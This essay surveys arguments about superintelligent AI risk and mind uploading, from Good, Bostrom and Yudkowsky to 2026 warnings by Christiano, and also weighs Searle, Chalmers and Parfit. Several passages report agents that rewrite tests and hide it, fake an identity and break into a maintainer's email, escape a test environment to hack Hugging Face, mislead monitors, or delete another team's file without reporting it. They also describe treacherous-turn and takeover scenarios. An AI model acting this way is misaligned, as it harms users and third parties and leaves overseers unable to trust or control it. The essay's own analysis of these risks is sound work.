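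The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said that nobody would bother to build a machine as clever as a person, since there is an easier way to make people. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought that for double the cost it could probably be ultra-intelligent. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat retells the exchange in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an online extract from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013).

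Writers who quote the paragraph usually leave out the proviso about docility and the paper's first sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building the machine early. Barrat attributes this claim to the Cold War and to Good's years at Bletchley Park, where early computers helped defeat Germany. Good also expected the machines to cause social problems, including unemployment, but thought they might solve these along with the older ones.

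According to Barrat, Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gave Good an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In the passage Barrat prints, Good quotes his old opening line and "now suspects" that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thinks that international competition will stop anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines, and that people are lemmings.

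The report is credible, though it rests on a private document. Barrat quotes the passage at length, and its opening line matches the copy of the 1965 paper that Virginia Tech, Good's university, keeps online. The paper also already contains one of the biography's gloomier remarks, that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Barrat calls the change a U-turn, which fairly describes Good's mood, but Good withdrew none of the steps in his argument. He had always said that the outcome would be good only if the machine was docile, and by 1998 he no longer expected it to be.

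### Artilects, paper clips and alien organisms

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to a wide readership in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He got the worry from Kurzweil, who had given him an advance copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage in the book describes people handing over more and more decisions to machines until they are too dependent on the machines to switch them off. Joy found it convincing, then turned the page and discovered that Kurzweil was quoting the Unabomber's manifesto.

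Joy added the danger of self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a nanobot or a robot that can copy itself may go on spreading, and a small group could make one without rare materials or a large factory. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research. But he accepted the hopeful version's forecasts. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as in 2000, and thought this would be enough to realise what Kurzweil and Moravec dreamed of.

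Hugo de Garis, the pessimist of the *Horizon* film, called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *Introducing humans version 2.0*, an article for the BBC's website on the day of the broadcast, van der Pool (2006) reported de Garis's belief that within years artilects would exceed human intelligence by a factor of millions and seem "almost God-like". They might regard people as mosquitoes, he said, and wipe them out as pests. De Garis was helping to build the neural networks he feared, and van der Pool described him as deeply conflicted. De Garis's book *The Artilect War* (2005) also describes a war between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would rather kill the Cosmists than let them. Billions of people die in this war before any machine acts.

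The mosquito comparison is weaker than it sounds. People kill mosquitoes because mosquitoes bite and carry malaria, but an artilect millions of times cleverer than a person would have little to fear from people. People do far more harm to insects they have no wish to kill, by draining marshes or ploughing fields where the insects live.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, based his case on this sort of indifference. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) listed machine intelligence beside nuclear war among the threats to human survival. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued for the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paper clips. He also argued that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The paper clip machine will make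 more clips if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gets more matter and energy. Human beings are made of matter, need energy and could switch the machine off, so it would destroy them without any hostility.

Bostrom's other addition is the "treacherous turn". A machine too weak to defeat people has a reason to behave well, since people will give more power to a machine they trust. It would turn on them only when it expected to win, so its good behaviour before then would be very weak evidence that it was safe.

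Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and hoped that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits if people could control it. His definition of superintelligence, which Fitch quotes to him in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*, closely follows Good's, but requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all" fields of interest rather than all. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, a technology think tank with transhumanist roots, complained that the paper-clip scenario was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat when it might also be an opportunity.

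Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the starkest version in 2025 under the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute. Bostrom wrote before modern chatbots existed, and his paper-clip machine has a definite goal that somebody chose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody chooses an AI's goals in that sense. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and any drives that result need only have produced good scores in training. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy.

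Soares gave a more everyday example in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Users ask an AI to fix a program so that it passes a test, and the AI rewrites the test instead. When they object, it admits the mistake and then does it again, this time hiding what it did. He suggested thinking of such systems as "a strange alien organism" more than as traditional computer programs. Yudkowsky considers this deadly because people will have no second chance. In his TED talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), he said that they must get an unprecedented engineering problem right on the "first critical try", since a superintelligence that escapes control will not let them correct it.

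All these writers agree with Kurzweil that a computer can be intelligent, that machine intelligence can exceed the human level, and that clever machines will speed up the making of cleverer ones. Not all of them share his confidence in hardware. The Singularity Institute wrote that AI was probably a software problem needing new insight, and would not simply "fall to Moore's Law". Not all of them present the outcome as certain, either. The institute remarked that if it were, there would be no point in trying to intervene.

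The main disagreement is about whether the machines will share human goals. Kurzweil answers that the machines will be part of us. A merger might settle the matter if it came first, but on his own timetable it comes last, which leaves up to sixteen years in which the machines are very clever and at least partly separate from us.

### The warnings of November 2026

For decades most of the people who gave these warnings were outside the companies that build AI, but Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and had later run safety work at the US government's AI agency. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, named after Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. Field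 (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, her report for Forbes Australia, quotes his main claim, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

In the transcript, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano described a takeover in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and decide what happens on Earth. A person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die, but he did not equate takeover with extinction. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, and he hoped the real figure was much lower. He said he had no quantitative model and that any number was a subjective opinion. In September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un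 riesgo alto* (2026), he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three.

He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, kills roughly one Canadian in four, so his remark implies that a typical listener's chance of dying because of AI is more than about 25 per cent. That is higher than his September figure, but it covers a whole lifetime, and he said that much of the risk lies more than three years ahead.

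Christiano's reasons combine Good's intelligence explosion with Soares's complaint about training. Companies want AI to do their research, and if it can, each improvement will speed up the next. Infobae reports that he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems did under 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier and now do around 40 per cent. In two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. Training also rewards systems for high scores, and some have gone to great lengths to get them.

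Field describes one of his examples, an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the person who maintained the code stood in its way, the agent created a second identity that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and it broke into the maintainer's email. The other is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. These attacks hit real people's systems, and they are much better evidence than a thought experiment about paper clips. But Christiano himself described the harm so far as "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

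Hinton, who introduced him, said he had spent his career assuming that neural networks cleverer than people would be a good thing. He compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and said nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. This is an analogy, and there are exceptions, such as a baby's influence over its parents. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) recalls that in December 2024 Hinton put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years. After hearing Christiano talk about the next eighteen months, he called the prospect terrifying and planned to repeat it to government leaders that Friday. The next week he told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl'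 is coming*, that companies were creating "alien beings", an image much like the one Soares had used.

On 24 November the news site Axios, which had spoken to more than two dozen people, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main worries. Training by reward can teach a system to game its tests, and the most advanced internal systems had reportedly given deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

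Employees' fears carry some weight because they have seen systems that outsiders have not, but this also makes the fears hard to check. Axios's sources are anonymous, and Christiano complained that the companies hold most of the important evidence. He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had spent weeks reading private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

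### The wish to dominate

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this fear comes from confusing intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the end has to come from somewhere else. People are often both clever and domineering because natural selection, a competition, produced them. Engineers design machines and have no reason to add a desire for power.

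Bostrom agrees with the premise. His orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, so a clever machine need be neither cruel nor kind. The Singularity Institute had anticipated Pinker's complaint in a passage headed "Indifference, Not Malice". It dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and argued that machines may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. The dispute is therefore about where a machine's goals come from. Pinker trusts engineers to specify them and to test the machine before giving it any power, while Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can do neither reliably.

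Pinker also finds the paper-clip story self-defeating, because a machine clever enough to rearrange the planet's atoms would surely be clever enough to see that its owner didn't want the planet turned into paper clips. But evidence from current models suggests that a machine can know what people want without acting on it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI systems that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR found that the systems understood what users intended and disavowed cheating when asked about it, but cheated anyway.

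Bostrom's argument is weaker for tasks with limited goals, which most tasks have. His machine seizes resources because its goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and it can always make more. A system asked to book a flight needs only a little money and a web browser. The usual reply is that a machine might still seize extra resources to make success more certain, and the Hugging Face incident lends this some support. The agents had a limited task and took over the computers running their evaluation because that helped them pass it. Wiblin's introduction to the lectures lists what the incident lacked compared with a real takeover, chiefly the treatment of humans as obstacles and the ambition to seize control completely. The agent that invented a user to mislead a maintainer did treat a human as an obstacle, but neither case involved an attempt to hold power beyond what the task required.

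### The speed of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the timetable in "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay in which they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories had electric motors for some forty years before they gained much from them, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals, banks and armies have good reasons for being slow to hand important decisions to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust a system with major tasks only after it has proved itself on minor ones. They think that power matters more than intelligence, and that people can limit a system's power with familiar tools such as audits, restricted access and the ability to shut it down.

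The philosopher Vincent Müller lends them some support. Writing about AI policy in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he suspects that people who work on ethics and policy tend to overestimate the threats from a new technology and underestimate how much existing regulation can do.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that machines will push people aside as soon as they can do people's jobs. It is weaker against Christiano, whose takeover scenario does not depend on customers adopting the systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or bank had adopted them. Adoption is also quick in AI research, since the companies that build the systems are their own first users. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded in the reply to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI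 Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano told his audience that refusing to use AI has its own risks when rivals are using it. This competition puts pressure on the cautious institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

They could answer that a hacked platform is a security failure, and that companies know how to lock down a test environment better than OpenAI did. That may be right for systems about as capable as today's. Whether it stays right depends on how far ahead of their guards the systems get, so the argument returns to Good's explosion.

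### Measuring how often agents cheat

Tests of current models bear on part of this dispute. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its safety test results on a website, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, one test measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

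OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent). TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that even a small rate adds up, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent with a hundred opportunities would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once.

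These figures show that training often produces systems that do something other than what their users asked, a premise that Yudkowsky and Soares need and Pinker doubts. The rate of cheating varies nearly eightyfold between models, and eightfold between two models from Google. The model that cheats least is also among the most capable, so cheating does not simply rise with intelligence, and companies can apparently reduce it.

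There is no known way to convert these figures into a probability of extinction. Deleting a colleague's file shows neither a wish to take over nor the ability to do it. Test results also depend heavily on details. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* ran four scenarios on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference.

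Low figures are also hard to interpret because a model may score well either by no longer cheating or by cheating less visibly, and Christiano warns that penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly. Even with perfect detection, a clean record of a thousand runs would show only that the true rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent. A clean record of a million would still be consistent with 3,000 incidents in a billion runs. If one successful takeover is enough to displace humanity, no practical number of tests can rule it out. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, expects real warning signs to be confusing and ambiguous, and to appear while companies are in a hurry. But people who hold the fearful view also have to say what result would reassure them. If they treat a high cheating rate as confirming the danger and a low one as showing only that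 the machine is hiding it, the tests can't count as evidence for either side.

Experiments on whether minor cheating leads to serious cheating would be more informative than the rates alone. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a model that was trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating and then also cheated when doing so meant causing serious harm and evading oversight. The paper calls this "some evidence" that the habit spreads, but warns that the model may have behaved this way partly because it recognised that it was in a test.

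## The objection that a mind cannot be moved into a computer

In the fearful version of the story, the machine could displace humanity without feeling anything or being anyone in particular. In the hopeful version, the program that wakes up after Moravec's operation has to be conscious and has to be the patient. Popular debate often reduces the doubts about this to the complaint that a mind isn't software. But a person can doubt that a computer could reproduce a brain's workings, or accept that and doubt that the result would feel anything, or accept both and doubt that it would be the patient. Only the first doubt is a reason to think whole brain emulation impossible. The others are reasons to doubt that it would give people what they hope to get from it.

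### Whether a computer can do what a brain does

Miguel Nicolelis, whose experiments with monkeys appear in the BBC film, later became a blunt opponent of the Singularity. In 2013 MIT Technology Review quoted him calling it "a bunch of hot air" and saying that the brain is not computable. He thinks consciousness comes from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel also argue that the brain is only partly digital. Neurons fire in separate pulses, but their currents also create continuous electromagnetic fields that act back on the neurons, and a digital computer can only approximate these fields. The film presented his monkey experiments as a step towards uploading. Nicolelis has spent his career connecting brains to machines, but he does not believe this work will lead to uploading.

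Unpredictable things can be computable, though. The weather is nonlinear, and forecasts become useless after about two weeks, but a simulated atmosphere still produces the kind of storms that real ones do. Similarly, an emulation of Nicolelis would have to say the kind of thing he might say, not predict his exact words, which could themselves change if a few of his neurons fired a millisecond later. The continuous fields are no barrier in principle either. A computer can approximate a continuous quantity as finely as needed, and neurons are noisy, so an error much smaller than the noise should make no difference. If the fields matter, an emulation must include them, which takes more computation but is not impossible.

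Uploading a mind would require separating it from the body as a pattern that follows rules. In *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that this mistakes a description of the mind for the mind itself, an error the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the fallacy of misplaced concreteness" in 1925. Jaeger puts the chance that uploading will ever make anyone immortal at "basically zero". His alternative, "Minds are what bodies do", is the subtitle of Flux's reprint, *The myth of mind uploading*.

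Jaeger's main objection is to replacing neurons one by one, which he compares with the Ship of Theseus. The Athenians kept that ship seaworthy by replacing its planks as they rotted, until no original plank remained. A new plank can do an old plank's job because a shipwright decided in advance what that job was, but nobody decided what a neuron's job is. A neuron grows and repairs itself, responds to hormones and to cells that are not neurons, and behaves differently according to its history and its neighbours. Researchers assign it a function depending on what they can measure and what they want to explain. Jaeger writes that "cells are not planks" and concludes that nobody could list in advance everything a replacement would have to do.

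He also argues, more ambitiously, that no computer could do a cell's job even if it had a complete list of the tasks the cell performs today. In a living cell, enzymes string amino acids into chains, and the chains fold into working proteins only if the cell's interior has the right acidity and salts. Pumps in the membrane maintain those conditions, and the pumps are themselves folded proteins. Each process exists only because the others do, and the cell's rules come from inside it. Engineers determine a computer's hardware from outside, and the software cannot rebuild the machine it runs on. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen concluded from such circularity that no simulation can capture everything an organism might go on to do. Jaeger compares this to Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent set of rules for arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic.

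The practical argument is strong, because nobody knows how much of a neuron matters to the mind, and a device that passed every test might still lack something that nobody thought to test. The argument that uploading is impossible in principle is weaker. Jaeger writes that Rosen proved his result, but immediately afterwards calls it a conjecture. Even if the result is true, a simulation that misses some of a cell's possible futures might include all the ones that matter to a person. Antidepressants, small strokes and forty years of ageing all change what neurons do, but they don't usually turn someone into a different person.

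Jaeger also insists that life involves no magic and breaks no law of physics. If so, a computer that tracked every molecule in a neuron ought to reproduce the neuron's behaviour, even if this took an absurd amount of computation. He can reject this conclusion only because he holds that physical laws constrain the relations inside an organism without determining them. The argument that uploading is impossible in principle depends on that claim, which few physicists would accept.

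He also dismisses all talk of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as "moot speculation", but that doesn't follow from his argument against uploading. An emulation has to do what cells do, whereas a machine only has to outperform people to displace them. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without manufacturing their own parts as cells do.

### Whether a simulated brain is a mind

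The American philosopher John Searle was willing to suppose that a program could imitate a person perfectly. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) he imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle thought it could not understand Chinese either.

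One reply at the time, in effect the proposal for uploading, was that the program should simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by giving the man in the room a set of water pipes in which each junction stands for a connection between neurons. The man looks up which valves to turn, the water flows as the signals would, and the right answer comes out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

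The usual response is that the man is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron understands Chinese either. Searle replied that the man could memorise the whole arrangement, run it in his head, and still not understand. His opponents say that a second mind would then be running on the man's brain, and that his ignorance is no evidence against it. The scale of the example should make anyone wary of their reaction to it, including the feeling that this last reply is desperate, because nobody has a reliable sense of what a system so large and slow would understand. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each carried one signal per second, a man turning one valve per second would need about three million years to simulate a single second of thought.

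Searle also remarked that a simulated fire burns nothing down. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whose *Mind uploading* (2014) replies to a defence of uploading by the Australian philosopher David Chalmers, has long used photosynthesis to make the same point, since a computer can model the process in every detail and produce no sugar. Chalmers agrees about such cases, but points out in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer. A simulation preserves properties that depend only on how a thing's parts affect one another, such as the ability to play chess, but not those that depend on what the thing is made of. The examples of fire and sugar therefore settle nothing about uploading until someone shows that a mind depends on what it is made of, and reasoning and feeling could differ in this respect.

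Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who popularised the term "virtual reality", doubted that the brain contains a computation that uploading could preserve. In "You Can't Argue with a Zombie" (1995), he asked readers to imagine that a computer simulates your brain, so that your mind amounts to a very long list of numbers. He then asked them to imagine measuring a meteor shower, which produces another long list of numbers. A sufficiently ingenious person could design a computer that runs the meteors' list as the program for your brain. If the right numbers are enough for consciousness, then the meteor shower is conscious. Lanier thought a thing counts as a computer only because conscious people interpret it as one, so computation could hardly explain consciousness.

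This is a good argument against the view, suggested by Moravec's comparison with a printed message, that a person is only a pattern. It works less well against Chalmers. The meteors match the program only once, and only because someone built the match afterwards. A computer running your emulation would also have responded sensibly if a friend had asked it a different question, and no interpretation gives the meteors that ability. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on the network of causes behind such responses, which a machine has or lacks regardless of who is looking at it.

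Searle held that consciousness depends on particular powers of living tissue. He called this view "biological naturalism", a label that Jaeger adopts. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth (2026), a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends a related but more cautious view, that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. On any such view, engineers might succeed completely in building an emulation that recognises the patient's wife and remembers the holiday in Spain, and it would still not be conscious. One objection to these views is that they explain so little. As Chalmers says, nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but nobody knows how neurons do it either, and no one has found the difference between them that matters.

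### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers also makes a positive argument, using a gentler version of Moravec's operation. Tiny robots enter the brain, and each attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place. Chalmers assumes that the imitation is perfect, so that the same input always produces the same output. The patient must then behave exactly as they would have without the operation, even when a doctor asks how they feel. Their consciousness either vanishes suddenly, fades gradually or stays as it was.

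Suppose consciousness vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced. The surgeons could replace that neuron in ten smaller steps, and the same question would come up at each step. Either consciousness fades over the steps, or replacing some even smaller part switches off the whole mind. Chalmers finds the second possibility extremely unlikely, and everyday neuron loss supports him. The Danish researchers Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated in 1997 that an adult loses about 85,000 neurons a day from the cortex, yet people remain conscious.

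Consciousness might instead fade. Halfway through the replacement of their neurons, the patient might see only in black and white. But their behaviour has not changed, so they still admire the red of a tomato and insist that nothing is different. They are conscious and apparently sane, but badly wrong about what they are experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is too strange to believe, which leaves only the possibility that consciousness stays. It should then still be there when the last neuron has gone and the whole brain is a computation.

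Jaeger and Nicolelis deny that a computer could imitate a brain perfectly. Jaeger objects that the argument depends on neurons mattering only through the pulses they send. That is unfair to Chalmers, who includes parts smaller than neurons and other kinds of cells wherever they are relevant. But Chalmers does openly assume that a computer can imitate all of them. Critics who reject this assumption are objecting to emulation itself, so they need not address consciousness.

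Jaeger further objects that any swap takes time, that a brain cannot be taken out of service as a ship can in dry dock, and that an interruption would be lethal. But surgeons do something close to this in some operations on the aorta, when they cool the patient to around 18°C and stop the blood flow for about half an hour. The brain's electrical activity ceases, and patients commonly wake with their memories and character intact.

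A critic who accepts that chips could imitate neurons has to argue that consciousness would either vanish suddenly or fade as the chips replaced the neurons. Searle tried to defend a version of the fading in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). His patient goes blind as the chips go in and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. This conflicts with the experiment's assumption that every remaining neuron fires just as it would have without the chips, which leaves nowhere for the patient's horror to occur. The critic therefore has to say that the patient notices nothing.

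That is less absurd than Chalmers suggests. People with Anton's syndrome, a rare result of damage to the visual cortex, are blind but sincerely insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that their brains are malfunctioning, while his patient's reasoning works perfectly. But anyone who thinks that feeling depends on living tissue should expect feeling to disappear with the tissue while reasoning continues. They would therefore have to deny the premise that a well-functioning mind cannot be badly wrong about its own experience. Denying it is uncomfortable but not contradictory, so the argument makes the biological view harder to accept without refuting it.

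Chalmers also predicts that most people will stop worrying once their friends and relatives have artificial neurons and seem normal. He is probably right, but that isn't evidence that a mind can be moved into a computer. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier observed that when someone can no longer tell a machine from a human, the machine may have become cleverer or the person may have lowered their standards. Millions of people already talk to chatbots as friends, and their affection is little evidence that the chatbots feel anything.

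### The original who survives

Even if the copy is conscious, it may not be the same person as the original. This doubt is easiest to see when the scan does no damage. Suppose Dave is scanned on Monday. On Tuesday there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood and think they are Dave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and family, and most people would say he has every right to, because he is Dave. DigiDave then seems to be somebody else, however closely he resembles Dave. The scan has also left BioDave as mortal as before.

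If the scanner destroys Dave's brain as it reads it, DigiDave wakes up in the same condition as when Dave survived the scan. The only difference is that the original Dave is dead. If DigiDave wasn't Dave when Dave survived, it is hard to see how killing Dave could turn DigiDave into him.

If DigiDave is Dave in both cases, as a defender of uploading might say, then he is the same person as BioDave, who is also Dave. An ethicist on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that they cannot be the same person, because one can die while the other lives on. The writer compares the case to identical twins, which form when an early embryo splits. Each twin has an equal claim to be the original embryo, but since there are two, neither can simply be the same individual as the embryo.

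Another defence holds that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected with them. If BioDave survives the scan, he is Dave, and if he doesn't, DigiDave is. This gives uploaders the answer they want, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happens to a different body. If a nurse forgot to switch on the destructive part of the scanner, DigiDave would not be Dave, even though DigiDave himself would be no different.

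Derek Parfit, the British philosopher, offered a more radical reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that surgeons put the two halves of one person's brain into two new bodies, and that both patients wake up with the old memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be the original. But if only one half had survived, everyone would have called the operation a success, and it seems odd to call it a death because both halves survived. Parfit concluded that people should care about the continuity of memory, intention and character, which can branch, rather than about identity. Chalmers extends the idea to uploading, so that Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave while being identical to neither.

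This is probably the best reply available, but it also makes uploading less appealing. Parfit thought that being replaced by a replica was about as good as ordinary survival, partly because he thought ordinary survival involves less than people suppose. In his view, no further self persists from one day to the next, whether a person is scanned and copied or just sleeps. He found this consoling, and wrote that he came to care less about his own death. Someone who accepts his view has less reason to fear destructive uploading, but by the same reasoning also has less reason to want to live for a thousand years.

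Moravec's procedure seems to avoid the problem, because the patient turns into the program bit by bit and no second Dave appears. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. The patient after one month is surely still Dave, and each month's patient is surely the same person as the month before's, so the patient after 100 months is Dave too. The replacement could then be sped up to take hours, minutes or seconds. If no speed kills him, replacing the whole brain at once should not kill him either. This conclusion contradicts the one about BioDave, so one of the arguments must contain a mistake.

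Arguments built from small steps are unreliable. Removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, but after enough removals there is no heap. Similarly, Dave might survive each month almost completely but hardly survive the process as a whole. Chalmers answers that the matter in a brain is replaced over the years anyway, so if gradual change kills people, everyone is already dying of it.

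Gradual replacement faces a further difficulty. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined someone collecting the ship's old planks and building a second ship from them. A surgeon could likewise keep each neuron alive and reassemble Dave's brain in another body. There would then be two claimants to being Dave, as with the harmless scan, and the one with the original neurons would have a strong case. Gradual replacement avoids this rival only because nobody keeps the old neurons. It does offer an unbroken stream of consciousness, so anyone who thinks survival consists in that stream has a reason to prefer it.

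Chalmers does not claim to have settled the question. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and would happily choose it over staying in a biological brain that had become much slower than the machines around it. He is inclined to think a person would survive destructive uploading too, but he would hesitate to undergo it.

Jonah Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind can move to a computer only if it is an abstract object, like a novel, and not a particular thing, like one printed copy. There could then be many instances of Dave, just as there are many copies of a book. Moravec would accept this, since he said much the same about messages. But the main theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing, and Goldwater concludes that Chalmers, who does not treat minds as abstract, has no sound defence of uploading. Dave also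 has interests, which a novel lacks. *War and Peace* survives when one copy burns but that copy does not, so it matters to Dave whether he is like the novel or the copy.

Wang (2026), a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, combines the doubts about feeling and identity into a dilemma. If the upload is not conscious, its survival is empty, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". The first half is hard to dispute from the patient's point of view. The second half needs an argument, because Parfit and Moravec would deny that the upload is an "it". Wang argues that a consciousness cannot be separated from the physical conditions that produce it, which is close to Jaeger's view of minds.

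Even if the identity objection is correct, it shows only that uploading would not let Dave survive, which is what he paid for. DigiDave could still work, think, suffer and enjoy himself. Dave's children might be glad of him, and Moravec's hope of saving people's knowledge when they die would come true.

### How philosophers answer

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a late-2020 survey of 1,785 academic philosophers. About a thousand of them gave a view on whether a person survives if their brain is replaced by a digital emulation. Of these, 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.4 per cent gave another answer. Among 91 philosophers of mind at leading departments, a slightly larger share, 34 per cent, chose survival, and 52 per cent chose death. No later survey seems to have asked philosophers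 this question.

A related question, about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter, helps to show what worries them. The copy is flesh and blood, so the question of whether silicon can feel does not arise. Even so, 40.1 per cent answered that the person dies and 35.2 per cent that the person survives. Most of the opposition to uploading would therefore probably remain if everyone agreed that the upload was conscious. The computer adds about 14 percentage points of opposition, though the comparison is rough because more people answered the teletransporter question.

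The answers also vary with people's theories of what a person is. In an earlier survey, in 2009, 67 per cent of those who thought that identity depends on psychological continuity said the teletransporter's passenger survives, compared with 12 per cent of those who thought it depends on the living body. In 2020 the psychological view was the most popular, at 43.7 per cent, against 19.1 per cent for the biological view. Many philosophers therefore hold a theory that might allow a person to survive uploading, yet still think it would kill them. Some may doubt that the upload would be conscious. Two thirds of those who answered a question about Searle's Chinese room agreed with him that the man's performance involves no understanding.

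These figures describe opinion in an unrepresentative part of one profession. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers approached completed the survey, and many answered the uploading question only because they chose to do extra questions. Bourget and Chalmers warn that both facts bias the results. Philosophers also have no record of successful prediction on this subject. But the survey does show that a person can know the arguments for uploading and still reject it.

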